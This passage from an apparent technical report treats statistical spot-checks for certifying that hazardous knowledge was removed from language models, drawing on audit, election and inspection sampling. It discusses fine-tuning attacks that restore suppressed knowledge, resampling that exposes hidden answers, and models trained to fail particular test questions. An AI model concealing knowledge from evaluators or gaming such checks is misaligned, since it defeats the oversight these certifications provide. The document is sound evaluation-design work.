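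International auditing standards contain a similar minimum, but in August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes them, proposed letting auditors rely on tests of controls alone in narrow circumstances. According to the Australian standard-setter AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), inherent risk could not be at the higher end of the scale, the risk could not be one that auditors class as significant, and the controls would have to reduce it to an acceptably low level. *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), from New Zealand's regulator, the XRB, says the IAASB wants to reinforce its newer, more robust rules for assessing risk. In return, auditors would have to judge whether their evidence was sufficient overall and document more of their reasoning. Comments are due by December 15, 2026, and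 the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final standards.

Certifying knowledge removal would not meet the proposed conditions. Inherent risk is near its maximum for much of the knowledge a certifier would care about, and nobody can yet show that a pipeline reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

A minimum amount of testing also protects the certifier against a bad estimate of control risk. Suppose the certifier sets control risk at 5% and skips testing, but the true figure is 50%. Half of the certified models would then hold the knowledge, and the certifier would have no way of knowing. If certification required 69 clean probes per model, the share of certified models holding the knowledge would fall to about 20%, and with 149 it would fall to just under 5%. The failed tests would also show that the estimate was too low. Under AS 2315, auditors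 should revise their risk assessments when a sample contains more misstatements than those assessments imply.

Relying on the process to justify fewer tests makes less sense for models than for financial audits, because tests of models are often quick. An auditor may have to write to a customer and chase the reply for every item in a sample, whereas a computer can ask a model another 80 multiple-choice questions in minutes. If control risk is 20%, asking all 149 questions instead of 69 cuts the chance that a certified model holds the knowledge from 5.9% to 1.2%. Certifiers should reduce testing only when the tests are expensive, such as long interviews by virologists or repeated attempts to retrain a large model.

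Requiring a minimum of substantive testing may lead auditors to decide that testing the controls as well isn't worth the trouble. AS 2301 limits this by requiring tests of controls wherever substantive tests alone can't provide enough evidence, which may happen when a company's records exist only in electronic form. A certifier can be in the same position when a model's knowledge is suppressed rather than removed, because detection risk may stay near 100% however many ordinary questions the certifier asks.

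## How many questions and attacks one spot-check needs

The size of a spot-check depends first on what the certifier samples, which could be questions on a forbidden subject, topics within that subject, attempts to attack the model, or variants of the model, such as compressed copies. One model's answers to a thousand questions are good evidence of how it would answer similar questions, but poor evidence of what it would do after fine-tuning.

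The AICPA sampling guide warns that results apply only to the population the auditor sampled. An auditor looking for goods that a company shipped but never billed won't find them by sampling bills. Similarly, a certifier who takes every question from textbooks won't learn whether the model knows laboratory tricks that aren't in textbooks.

The size of the subject hardly affects how many questions a spot-check needs. In one of the guide's examples, an auditor needs 87 items from a population of 500 and 93 from a population of 100,000.

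Whether the questions are independent matters much more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Its standard error, the usual measure of sampling noise, was three times the figure calculated by treating the questions as independent, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. If a certifier writes ten versions of a question about each of 15 facts, the 150 probes still cover only 15 facts. If a model retains 2% of the facts in the subject, there is a 26% chance that those 15 include at least one it retains. Rewording is still useful for getting past suppression.

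### When one right answer is a failure

Some questions are so specific that a model without the knowledge would almost never answer them correctly. The certifier can then fail the model for a single right answer. By the detection formula, if the model can answer a fraction p of such questions, n of them all miss the defect with probability (1 − p)^n. The certifier wants this to be no more than β, the accepted chance of a miss:

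(1 − p)^n ≤ β

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(β) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of questions the model can answer | 20% chance of a miss | 5% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 80 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a 5% chance of a miss, the number of questions n is roughly 3 divided by the defect rate p. Looking for a defect half as common therefore takes twice as many questions, while cutting the chance of a miss from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more. Tolerating a right answer also increases the number of questions needed. In the AICPA's tables, an auditor who allows one deviation instead of none needs 93 items instead of 59 to rule out a deviation rate of 5%.

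These numbers assume that every question produces a usable answer. If a model replies that it can't discuss the subject, it may lack the knowledge or be withholding it. Financial auditors face a similar problem when they can't find a selected document, and under the AICPA guide they should ordinarily count it as a deviation. A certifier might not be that strict, but shouldn't count refusals as clean answers. If a model refuses 30 of 149 questions and gets the rest wrong, the remaining 119 answers are enough to rule out a rate of 2.5%, but not 2%.

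Developers often use another language model to mark the answers. If the marker recognises only 80% of right answers, the certifier has to replace p with 0.8p, which raises the 149 questions to 186. Accepting wrong answers is worse for the developer. If the marker accepts 1% of them, a model that lacks the knowledge would still fail a 149-question test 78% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes measuring both error rates on a smaller set of labelled answers and adjusting the pass mark to match. For a test of a few hundred questions, it would be simpler to have an expert check every answer the marker accepts.

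### Asking the same question again

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Testers often have the model choose the most probable word every time instead. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found that this setting hides knowledge that reappears in normal use. They drew many answers to each question and scored the most revealing of every k answers. For almost all the unlearning methods they tested, leakage rose sharply as k increased.

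One of their questions asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. With random sampling turned off, models treated with three different unlearning methods all failed to answer. Given 64 tries, all of them produced the right number, 669. But so did a model retrained without the news article, presumably because 669 is a natural guess after 666. A certifier who allows 64 tries should therefore give a reference model 64 tries as well.

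Repetition can make a large difference. If a model has a 1% chance of revealing an answer on each try, it has a 47% chance of revealing it at least once in 64 tries. Repetition doesn't help with multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten tries.

### Multiple-choice tests

An ignorant model gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so the certifier can't fail it for one right answer. The certifier has to ask whether the score is higher than guessing would explain. For a true score s on n independent questions, the standard error is

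√(s(1 − s) / n)

With s at 25% and the 868 questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. If the certifier accepts a 5% chance of failing a model without the knowledge, the highest passing score is 1.645 standard errors above 25%, or 27.4%. A model whose true score was exactly 27.4% would fail only half the time. For an 80% chance of failing, its true score has to be about 0.84 standard errors higher, at 28.7%. The smallest rise the test can reliably detect is therefore about 3.7 points.

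If a model can answer a fraction k of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A rise of 3.7 points means that it can answer about 5% of the questions, or 43 of the 868, without guessing. Just 32 questions that can't be answered by guessing would have given the same 80% chance of finding that much knowledge. To find a model that can answer only 2% without guessing, the certifier would need about 5,200 multiple-choice questions or 80 that can't be guessed. Multiple-choice questions are popular because a computer can mark them without error, but guessing makes them very inefficient for finding small amounts of knowledge.

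A bigger problem is that a model can beat the 25% baseline without knowing any virology. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 34% on the 868 questions, six standard errors above guessing, while the unfiltered model scored 43%. A certifier using the pass mark of 27.4% would have failed the filtered models. But they scored at chance level without the answer options, which suggests that they were not recalling virology. On the full benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Practice with the format can also help, since further training on ordinary multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both filtered and unfiltered models by about two points.

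The certifier should therefore compare the model with a similar one that never learned the subject. This adds noise, because both scores are uncertain. For two models scoring around 34% on 868 questions, the smallest detectable difference is about 5.7 points. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because models tend to get the same questions right. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 4 points.

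Even these figures may be optimistic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, the detectable differences would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

### Sampling by topic

An average score over a whole subject can hide complete knowledge of one dangerous part of it. Suppose that 20 of the 868 questions concern a single technique, and that the model answers all 20 correctly but guesses on the rest. It would get about 15 more questions right than a model that guesses on every question, which raises its overall score by only 1.7 points. A test with a pass mark of 27.4% would catch it about one time in three. Scoring those 20 questions separately would make the knowledge obvious, because the model would get 100%.

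*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as failing if it performs worse than a set threshold on any group of inputs above some minimum size. A certifier would also have to choose the minimum size, by deciding how narrow a topic can be and still be dangerous. WMDP-Bio's six topics, such as dual-use virology, are probably too broad.

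Setting a separate limit for each topic gives an ignorant model more chances to fail by luck. With 43 topics of 20 questions each, an ignorant model has only a 4% chance of getting nine or more right on a given topic, but an 83% chance of doing so on at least one. Raising the limit from nine correct answers to 12 reduces that 83% chance to about 4%. A model that knows all the answers on a topic is still certain to fail, and one that knows half of them fails 76% of the time.

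The topics don't all need the same number of questions. Under the PCAOB standard on sampling, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, and sample the others. The standard also suggests dividing those others into groups of similar items, which can reduce the total sample. A certifier could likewise ask every available question about the few most dangerous techniques and sample the rest. Drawing questions at random from the whole benchmark would instead give more weight to whichever topics have more questions.

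### Attack runs

Fine-tuning attacks take much more compute than questions, so the samples of attacks are tiny. O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model four times. Two runs adjusted all of the model's weights, and two used LoRA, a method that takes less compute and trains a small set of added weights. They reported the mean and spread of the four results.

Suppose all four attacks on a model fail. If the runs were independent draws from one population of attacks, the certifier could use the zero-failure formula to conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 53% of such attacks succeed. If the two methods are treated separately, each has only two runs and the limit rises to 78%. To show that fewer than 5% succeed, the certifier would need 59 runs, all of which fail. At roughly $50 to $170 a run, that would cost between $3,000 and $10,000 for a model the size of O'Brien and colleagues'.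 Attacking a model a hundred times larger with the same training text would cost roughly a hundred times as much.

Four runs are still enough to rule out a reliable weakness. If an attack restored the knowledge nine times out of ten, the chance of it failing four times in a row would be 1 in 10,000. A small sample is therefore quite good at exposing safeguards that fail under any fine-tuning, as circuit breaking did.

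A small sample can't rule out an attack that works occasionally, or one that nobody tried. Repeating a recipe with a different random starting point shows how dependable it is, but an attacker can also change the data, the learning rate or the whole method, and needs only one success. If one recipe in ten works, a certifier who tries four at random will find none that works 66% of the time, while an attacker who tries 50 will succeed 99.5% of the time. For the same money, a certifier will usually learn more from four different attacks than from running one attack four times.

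For the same reason, the certificate should include the best attack's score as well as the average. If four attacked models score 25%, 26%, 27% and 42%, the mean is 30%, but the attacker keeps the model that scored 42%. O'Brien and colleagues reported means, which made sense for comparing which safeguards usually held up better, but a certifier needs to know how much an attacker could recover.

Picking the highest score produces false alarms. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each run, the chance of at least one is 19% over four runs and 95% over 59. The certifier can catch these by retesting the highest-scoring model on new questions. A score that was high by luck will usually drop on the retest, while a model that still knows the subject should score high again.

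A guarantee against untried attacks must define exactly which attacks it covers. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) provides such a guarantee for image generators. It sets an upper limit on the chance that adversarial prompts will produce an unwanted concept, as long as the prompts stay within a mathematically defined region of the model's internal representations. Some of the quantities in the calculation need about 12,270 samples each. For violent images from a model before unlearning, the limit was 73.7%, with 99% confidence. The guarantee does not cover attackers who retrain the model.

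### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

When each test is expensive, a certifier wants to stop testing as soon as the result is clear. Election officials in parts of the United States do this with risk-limiting audits, which check machine counts against paper ballots.

The officials first confirm that the paper trail is trustworthy, for example by comparing the number of ballots with the number of voters and checking the seals on the boxes. They then draw ballots at random and read them by hand. They stop once the sample gives strong enough evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit would fail to correct a wrong result.

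In one version, the officials keep a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the machines counted 60% of the votes for the reported winner of a two-candidate race. Each sampled ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the race was a tie, these changes cancel out on average. With a risk limit of 5%, the officials stop when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20. If the reported winner didn't win, the chance that the score ever gets that high is at most 5%, however often they check it. If the reported share is correct, they need about 150 ballots on average at 60% and about 3,800 at 52%.

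*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes scores of this kind as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence that the hypothesis is false. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow for repeated looks. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who keeps checking such a test as data come in is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. *CELEUS* (2026) makes a similar point about confidence intervals that testers keep updating to decide when to stop.

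A certifier could bet against the hypothesis that a model can answer at least 2% of forbidden questions. The simplest bet is that it can answer none. Each wrong answer then multiplies the score by 1/0.98, and one right answer reduces it to zero. The score reaches 20 after 149 wrong answers, the same number as in the zero-failure table. A more cautious bet, that the model can answer 0.5%, needs 198 wrong answers, but a right answer divides the score by four instead of reducing it to zero. About 91 more wrong answers make up that loss.

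Financial auditors use an older version with a few planned stopping points. In the AICPA's example, the auditor examines 50 items and stops if there are no deviations. If there are one, two or three, the auditor continues to 101 items, then 152, then 203, stopping at those points if the total is no more than one, two or three deviations respectively. The test fails as soon as a fourth deviation is found. If the true deviation rate is 0.5%, this takes 65 items on average, compared with 77 for a fixed sample.

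Stopping early saves the most questions when a model still has much of the knowledge. If the certifier fails a model at the first confirmed right answer, one that can answer 10% of the questions fails after ten questions on average. Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor choose each new question based on earlier answers, and they sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 questions. But a pass under their method shows only that this auditor's strategy found no failure. It certifies the whole system only if the strategy would eventually have found any existing failure, which nobody can guarantee when searching for hidden knowledge.

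Election audits use the process check differently from the audit risk model. Ballots are worth reading only if there is a secure paper trail, but having one doesn't let officials read fewer of them. A spot-check depends on the process audit in the same way. Auditors have to confirm that the tested weights are the ones the developer will release, and that the developer didn't train the model to fail those particular questions.

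A certifier also can't do the equivalent of the full hand count, because nobody can ask a model every possible question. So if the score hasn't reached 20 when the testing budget runs out, the certifier has to refuse the certificate.

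## How often to spot-check, and which models

A developer may release dozens of models a year, counting small updates, compressed copies and versions trained further for particular customers. A certifier who tested each one as thoroughly as the first would spend most of the budget on near-copies. Industrial inspectors face the same problem with batches of factory goods, and they have rules for deciding when a producer qualifies for lighter testing. Those rules are designed for long runs of similar products, which few AI developers have.

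### How manufacturers earn lighter testing

As part of continued process verification, drug makers sample a new process heavily, then sample less once they know how much it varies. The FDA suggests that the length of the period of heavy sampling should depend on production volume, the complexity of the process, how well the manufacturer understands it, and the manufacturer's experience with similar products. The manufacturer should also reassess the variation periodically, and can increase or reduce testing as a result. *Statistics and Process Validation*, a summary of FDA findings, describes a company that recommended lighter testing after two of its four qualification batches had failed. The company called this standard procedure, but the FDA objected that it lacked a scientific rationale.

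A certifier could likewise track each model's measured result instead of counting passes. Suppose a model passes if an attacker needs at least 3,000 training steps to restore the knowledge, and three successive models take 10,000, 7,000 and 4,000 steps. All three pass, but the number is falling by 3,000 each time, so the next model will probably fail.

Skip-lot sampling goes further and leaves some batches, or lots, untested. Harold F. Dodge introduced it in 1955, according to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990). In the common version, an inspector tests every lot until i in a row have passed, then tests each later lot with probability f. When a tested lot fails, the inspector goes back to testing every lot until another i have passed. If a share P of all lots would pass, and failures are independent, the share that the inspector tests in the long run is

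f / (f + (1 − f)P^i)

With i = 6, f = 10% and one lot in ten bad, the inspector tests only 17% of lots, so 83% of the bad ones go out untested.

Boarnet and Powell (2025) simulated this plan for US Army ammunition in *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*. When quality was steady and every lot was good, it cut testing by 87% without letting any bad lots through. When quality varied erratically from lot to lot, it cut testing by 70% but raised the share of bad lots accepted from 30% to 80%. When quality drifted over time, recent results predicted the next lot better, and the share rose only from 16% to 20%. Boarnet and Powell advise against skipping lots if accepting more bad ones could seriously harm the user.

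They also propose a version in which old results count for less. Earlier evidence keeps 80% of its weight with each new lot, so about half remains after three skipped lots. The inspector therefore becomes less certain and more likely to test.

The main international standard for inspecting lots, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), added skip-lot sampling in its third edition. It also has inspectors switch between normal, tightened and reduced inspection. Tightened inspection makes it harder for a lot to pass, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. The table combines the rules in FAO's *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling Plans*, a guide for food inspectors, with those in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*.

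| Current level | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 of 5 consecutive lots fail | Tightened inspection |
| Normal | 10 lots in a row pass | Reduced inspection |
| Reduced | 1 lot fails | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | 5 lots in a row pass | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | 5 lots fail | The inspector stops accepting lots by sampling |

The ten passes are a simplification, since SQC Online's chart requires a running score of at least 30 before inspection can be reduced. The rules favour caution, because inspection is tightened automatically but the responsible authority decides whether to reduce it.

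ISO intends the scheme for a continuing series of lots that one producer makes by one process. For a related standard, ISO tells users to use another method if the series is too short for the switching rules to work. The European drug-quality body EDQM lets manufacturers run some tests only on selected batches, but it wants critical tests run on every batch.

### How little a short record proves

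If a pipeline fails with probability r and the test never misses, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − r)^n. The highest failure rate that n passes leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is therefore

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Passes in a row | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed at three major models a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 26% | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 14% | 6.7 years |
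| 59 | 5% | 19.7 years |

A change of scale, architecture or data can make old results irrelevant long before a developer has built up such a record. An imperfect test also raises the limits. If it misses a quarter of the models that hold the knowledge, ten passes support a limit of 35% instead of 26%.

Minor releases add little to the record because they inherit most of their knowledge from the major models they update. With three major models and 20 updates, a certifier who counted all 23 releases as independent would put the limit at 12%, but three independent models support a limit no lower than 63%.

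### Which releases to test

A developer with three major releases a year has no record that could justify skipping the spot-check on any of them. Each release comes from a new training run in which the filter could have failed, and later versions will inherit any knowledge the filter let through. Testing them all would also take little compute, because four fine-tuning attacks like those on the *Deep Ignorance* models would add only about 0.2% to the number of training tokens.

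Sampling makes more sense for minor releases, but they can differ from their parent model in important ways. Compression rounds the weights, which could undo a small change that unlearning made. Further training can bring back suppressed knowledge, as training on Wikipedia articles did after circuit breaking, and a customer's own data may contain the forbidden subject. The certifier should therefore sort minor releases by what changed. A version trained on new biology text needs a full test, while one trained on customer-service conversations could go into the sampling pool if its parent had already withstood fine-tuning on unrelated text.

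Random sampling easily misses isolated failures. If one of 20 minor releases has regained the knowledge, a certifier who tests five at random has a 25% chance of finding it. If three have, the chance of finding at least one is 60%.

The certifier can reduce this risk by putting the standard questions to all 20 releases and doing attack runs and expert interviews on only a sample of them. US drug regulations in the eCFR similarly let a manufacturer accept a supplier's analysis of an ingredient if the manufacturer performs at least one identity test itself and checks at suitable intervals that the supplier's results are reliable. For a minor release, a certifier could accept the developer's own attack results if it repeated some of the attacks and confirmed that the developer had tested the weights being released.

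### Making it unprofitable to skip a step

Checks also affect how developers behave, and a few can be enough for that. Suppose a developer saves an amount g by skipping a step, such as running the filter on a late batch of data. If a check catches the omission with probability d and the penalty is F, the developer can expect to lose the check rate times d times F. Skipping the step doesn't pay if

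check rate > g / (dF)

If the step costs $200,000, the penalty for skipping it is $2 million and a check catches the omission half the time, the certifier has to check more than 20% of releases to make skipping the step cost more on average than doing it. For 20 releases a year, that means about four or five checks. So few checks would be nearly useless for estimating the failure rate, because even after four clean checks, a rate as high as 53% would remain plausible.

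The required spot-check rate depends heavily on d, the probability that a check catches the omission. If d is only 10%, a developer who cheats breaks even when the certifier checks every release. The certifier can raise d by inspecting the filter's logs during the same check, since the logs may show a skipped step even when the model passes the test.

The penalty also has to be likely. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 1.3% of investigations by European data-protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine, though some of the others may have found no violation. Even a likely penalty can't deter a team that doesn't know its filter is broken.

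### An auditing game for unlearning

Lin and colleagues study deterrence with a game between a company that must unlearn personal data and an auditor who checks the result. The company chooses ε, the limit in the definition of certified unlearning. A smaller ε means more thorough unlearning but a less accurate model. The accuracy loss is Gη²/ε, where η is the share of the data to be unlearned and G depends on the model.

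The auditor chooses m, the number of independent tests, and fails the company if any test finds a trace of the data. In the simplest version, the chance of detection is

1 − e^(−mε)

A company that fails pays a fine p and has to unlearn properly. The auditor wants thorough unlearning, but also wants the revenue from fines to exceed the cost of testing. If neither side sees the other's choice and each test costs c, the auditor's best number of tests is

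m = ln(pε/c) / ε

or none if ε is below c/p. As ε grows, this number rises at first and then falls, because careless unlearning is easy to catch.

Lin and colleagues conclude from this that, surprisingly, an auditor can test less and still catch more when deletion requests increase, if fines and the volume of requests are high enough. This is because the company unlearns less thoroughly to protect its model's accuracy. The effect is small in their setting, however. With a fine 20 times the cost of a test, raising the share of data the company has to unlearn from 5% to 25% reduces the number of tests from about 7.4 to 7.1 and increases the chance of detection from 64% to 72%. Lin and colleagues see a similar pattern in China, which combines steep fines with less frequent audits, but one country's policy is weak evidence for their model of auditing.

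They also find that the auditor does better, by its own measure of success, if it announces the number of tests in advance. In their simulations, announcing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563% and the company's by up to 41%. Much of the auditor's gain can come from spending less on tests. In the example with 5% of the data, announcing lets the auditor cut the number of tests from 7.4 to about 4.5, but the company then unlearns a little less thoroughly and the chance of detection falls from 64% to 53%. An auditor who cared mainly about deletion would instead announce more tests than it would run unannounced, because the company can respond only to tests it knows about.

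The simulations used a classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 parameters, so their figures may not apply to large language models. The game also assumes that worse unlearning is easier to detect, which is a more serious problem for hazardous knowledge. That assumption fails when knowledge is suppressed rather than removed, so a certifier shouldn't test less just because the developer had more to remove. Fines also count as a benefit to the auditor in the game, so the auditor may gain more from catching a violation than from preventing it, whereas a regulator worried about weapons should put prevention first.

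### Fixed, random and triggered checks

A certifier can announce how often it will check releases without announcing which ones. The known rate still deters the developer, who can't single out models for special care without knowing which ones the certifier will test.

A fixed annual audit is easy to plan and suits things that change slowly, such as who is allowed to change the filter. But a developer who knows the date can prepare for it. Unannounced checks prevent this, which is why European inspectors use them for makers of medical implants. However, they require the developer to keep its records ready all year, and an inspector may arrive when little is happening. Testing a model already on sale is simpler, because the certifier can buy access like any other customer.

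Checks triggered by a release or an incident focus testing where something has changed or gone wrong. But the developer often decides what to report and what to call it, and could avoid a full test by describing a major release as a minor one. The certificate should therefore define a major release by something measurable, such as the amount of new training.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors periodically examine governance and safety culture in depth, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a deployed model's behaviour. Each finding would list its assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer held, because changes to a system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

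### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is an illustration, not an established standard. It is for a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers and has three major and twenty minor releases a year. Four of the minor releases involve new scientific text or a change to the removal steps. A full test consists of four different fine-tuning attacks and 149 questions that a model can't answer by guessing.

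| Occasion | Number a year | Check | Attack runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major release | 3 | Process audit and full test before release | 12 |
| Minor release with a relevant change | 4 | Review of the change and full test before release | 16 |
| Other minor release | 16 | Questions for all, attacks and a check of the logs for about a quarter | About 16 |
| Unannounced check of a model in use | 2 | Questions, put through an ordinary customer account | 0 |
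| Serious incident | As needed | Full test of the model involved and its close relatives | 4 per model |

Apart from incidents, this comes to 3,725 questions and about 44 attack runs, compared with 92 runs if every release had a full test.

The certifier should randomly select ordinary minor releases for checks, giving each of the 16 a 25% chance independently of the others. If the certifier promised exactly four checks and had done all four by August, the developer would know that nobody would check the remaining releases. With independent selection, the number of checks varies from year to year, and there is a 1% chance that a year has none. The 25% rate is above the 20% in the deterrence example, and is high enough if a check catches the skipped step more than 40% of the time.

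A new developer would begin with full tests of every release. It could move to the lighter schedule after ten minor releases in a row had passed. After a confirmed failure, it would return to full tests until five in a row had passed. These numbers come from the ISO switching rules and are only conventions, since results from ten closely related models are weak evidence about a pipeline. A run of passes should never reduce the testing of major releases.

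A developer that publishes its weights should not get the lighter schedule, because it can't recall a model that fails a later check. Each of its 23 releases would need a full test before publication.

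## When both checks can fail for the same reason

The audit risk model multiplies control risk by detection risk, which assumes that a spot-check catches a pipeline's actual failures as reliably as it catches failures in general. This assumption will often be wrong, because the people who build the filter and the people who write the test may work from the same sources and overlook the same topics.

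### What a shared blind spot does to the numbers

In the earlier example, the pipeline fails for 200 of 1,000 models and the test misses 25% of the failures, so 50 defective models, or 5% of the total, pass. If the filter's word list and the test both came from papers about viruses, and half of the 200 defective models kept knowledge about bacterial toxins instead, the test would miss all 100 of those and 25 of the others. Then 125 defective models, or 12.5% of the total, would pass, and the share of passing models that are defective would rise from 5.9% to 13.5%.

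Asking more questions about viruses can't bring the 12.5% below 10%, because those questions don't test for knowledge of toxins. Adding a worse test drawn from different sources could lower it further. If the second test misses half of all failures, whatever the topic, it would let through 10% of models on its own. Using both tests would let through 6.25%, provided that their misses are otherwise independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that an AI safety technique that fails in different circumstances from the others can be more useful than a more reliable technique that fails when they do.

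Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this in software security, where AI models now both write code and check it. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder makes an error in situation x, and t(x) the chance that the tester misses it. If the two are independent within each situation, the overall chance that an error escapes is

E[b(X) t(X)] = E[b(X)] × E[t(X)] + Cov(b(X), t(X))

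The first term on the right is the familiar product. The covariance is positive when the builder and the tester tend to do badly in the same situations.

To measure the problem, Ghanem divides the tester's miss rate on the builder's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone else planted. In the example, the test misses 62.5% of the pipeline's failures. If it misses only 25% of models that a certifier has deliberately taught forbidden facts, the ratio is 2.5, and the certifier should multiply the 5% by 2.5. This method requires many known pipeline failures, which a developer could probably afford to produce only with small models.

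Experiments with software suggest that shared failures are normal. Ghanem describes a study by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately by people from one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the study with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million random inputs. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been expected to fail on fewer than one. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

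The closest precedent for combining an audit with a spot-check comes from nuclear power. The safety case for the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B plant had one argument from how engineers had developed the software and another from direct examination of the product. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculate how much confidence a second argument adds. In one example, each argument depends on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and even if the assumption is true, the argument has a 10% chance of being wrong. One argument therefore gives 81% confidence. They cautiously assume that when both assumptions are true, two arguments give no more confidence than one. If the assumptions are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are false, and the second argument raises confidence to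 89.1%. If that chance is 5%, confidence reaches only 85.5%, and if the assumptions are always false together, the second argument adds nothing. They doubt that independence is realistic, since discovering that one assumption is false suggests that the engineers didn't understand the system very well.

### The shared source in *Deep Ignorance*

Almost every part of the *Deep Ignorance* study drew on WMDP, the benchmark that supplied its definition of hazardous knowledge.

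| Part of the study | Where the hazardous material came from |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | Terms from WMDP's collection of hazardous papers |
| Classifier | The same papers, rewritten versions of them, and web pages that the list had flagged |
| Exam | WMDP questions, some of them written from papers in the collection |
| Fine-tuning attack | The same papers |
| Test with the answer supplied | Questions that Claude wrote from the papers' abstracts |

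The low scores are good evidence that filtering removed the kind of knowledge found in that collection, but weak evidence about any dangerous biology missing from it, because the list and the exam would both miss it too. The filter may well have removed knowledge that the exam doesn't test, since its list includes general laboratory terms such as "in situ hybridisation" and it removed more than 8% of all documents, but an exam drawn from the same collection can't confirm this.

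The shared source doesn't undermine the comparison between filtering and circuit breaking, since both were tested on the same questions. It even strengthens the fine-tuning result for WMDP's own topics. The papers behind WMDP's questions are about the best training data an attacker could want, and the filtered models still resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on them.

It is unclear how closely the questions follow the papers. *SHRED* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method, reports searching WMDP's document collections for keywords from each correct answer. The search found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. These figures are upper limits on the overlap, because they include coincidental matches. For instance, the word "special" in an answer about passwords matched "specially" in a text about Android phone memory. The researchers read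 five cybersecurity matches closely, and only one involved shared knowledge. They didn't do the same for biology, where the true overlap could also be well below 92.9%.

O'Brien and colleagues ran several additional tests, which mainly rule out other explanations for the scores. Dropping the easily guessed questions kept guesswork from counting as knowledge, and extra practice with multiple-choice questions showed that the filtered models weren't failing just because the format was unfamiliar. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia tested for suppression with text from outside WMDP. But all these tests used WMDP questions to measure the result, so none could reveal a topic that WMDP doesn't cover.

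The virology section of MMLU, a general benchmark older than WMDP, could have served as a partly independent test. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their two MMLU comparisons because its topics overlap with WMDP's. Reporting its score separately would have been an easy way to check whether the removal extended beyond WMDP's own questions, although MMLU's virology questions are fairly harmless.

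A different kind of test can also find knowledge that a developer thought it had filtered out. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had filtered its training data. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 37 examples to predict the virulence of influenza viruses from the model's activations. It did 77% better than the best such classifier for a general language model. They conclude that Evo 2 had probably learned harmful knowledge despite the filtering, although a model might also learn something about virulence from permitted sequences.

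### One definition of hazard

If the written definition of hazardous knowledge omits a technique, the developer won't filter it, the auditor won't object, and the tester won't ask about it. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) describes the same weakness in safety software. One team proves that a program meets its specification, and another runs the program and judges the results. Any reason to doubt the specification is also a reason to doubt the standard the second team judges by, so the two arguments are less independent than they look.

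The remedy is to have two groups of experts list the topics they consider dangerous before either sees the developer's definition. The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many topics both groups missed. If one group lists 40 topics, the other lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. The groups named 46 different topics between them, which leaves about four that neither thought of. This estimate assumes that the groups work independently. If they trained in the same field and worry about the same things, the true number of missing topics is probably higher.

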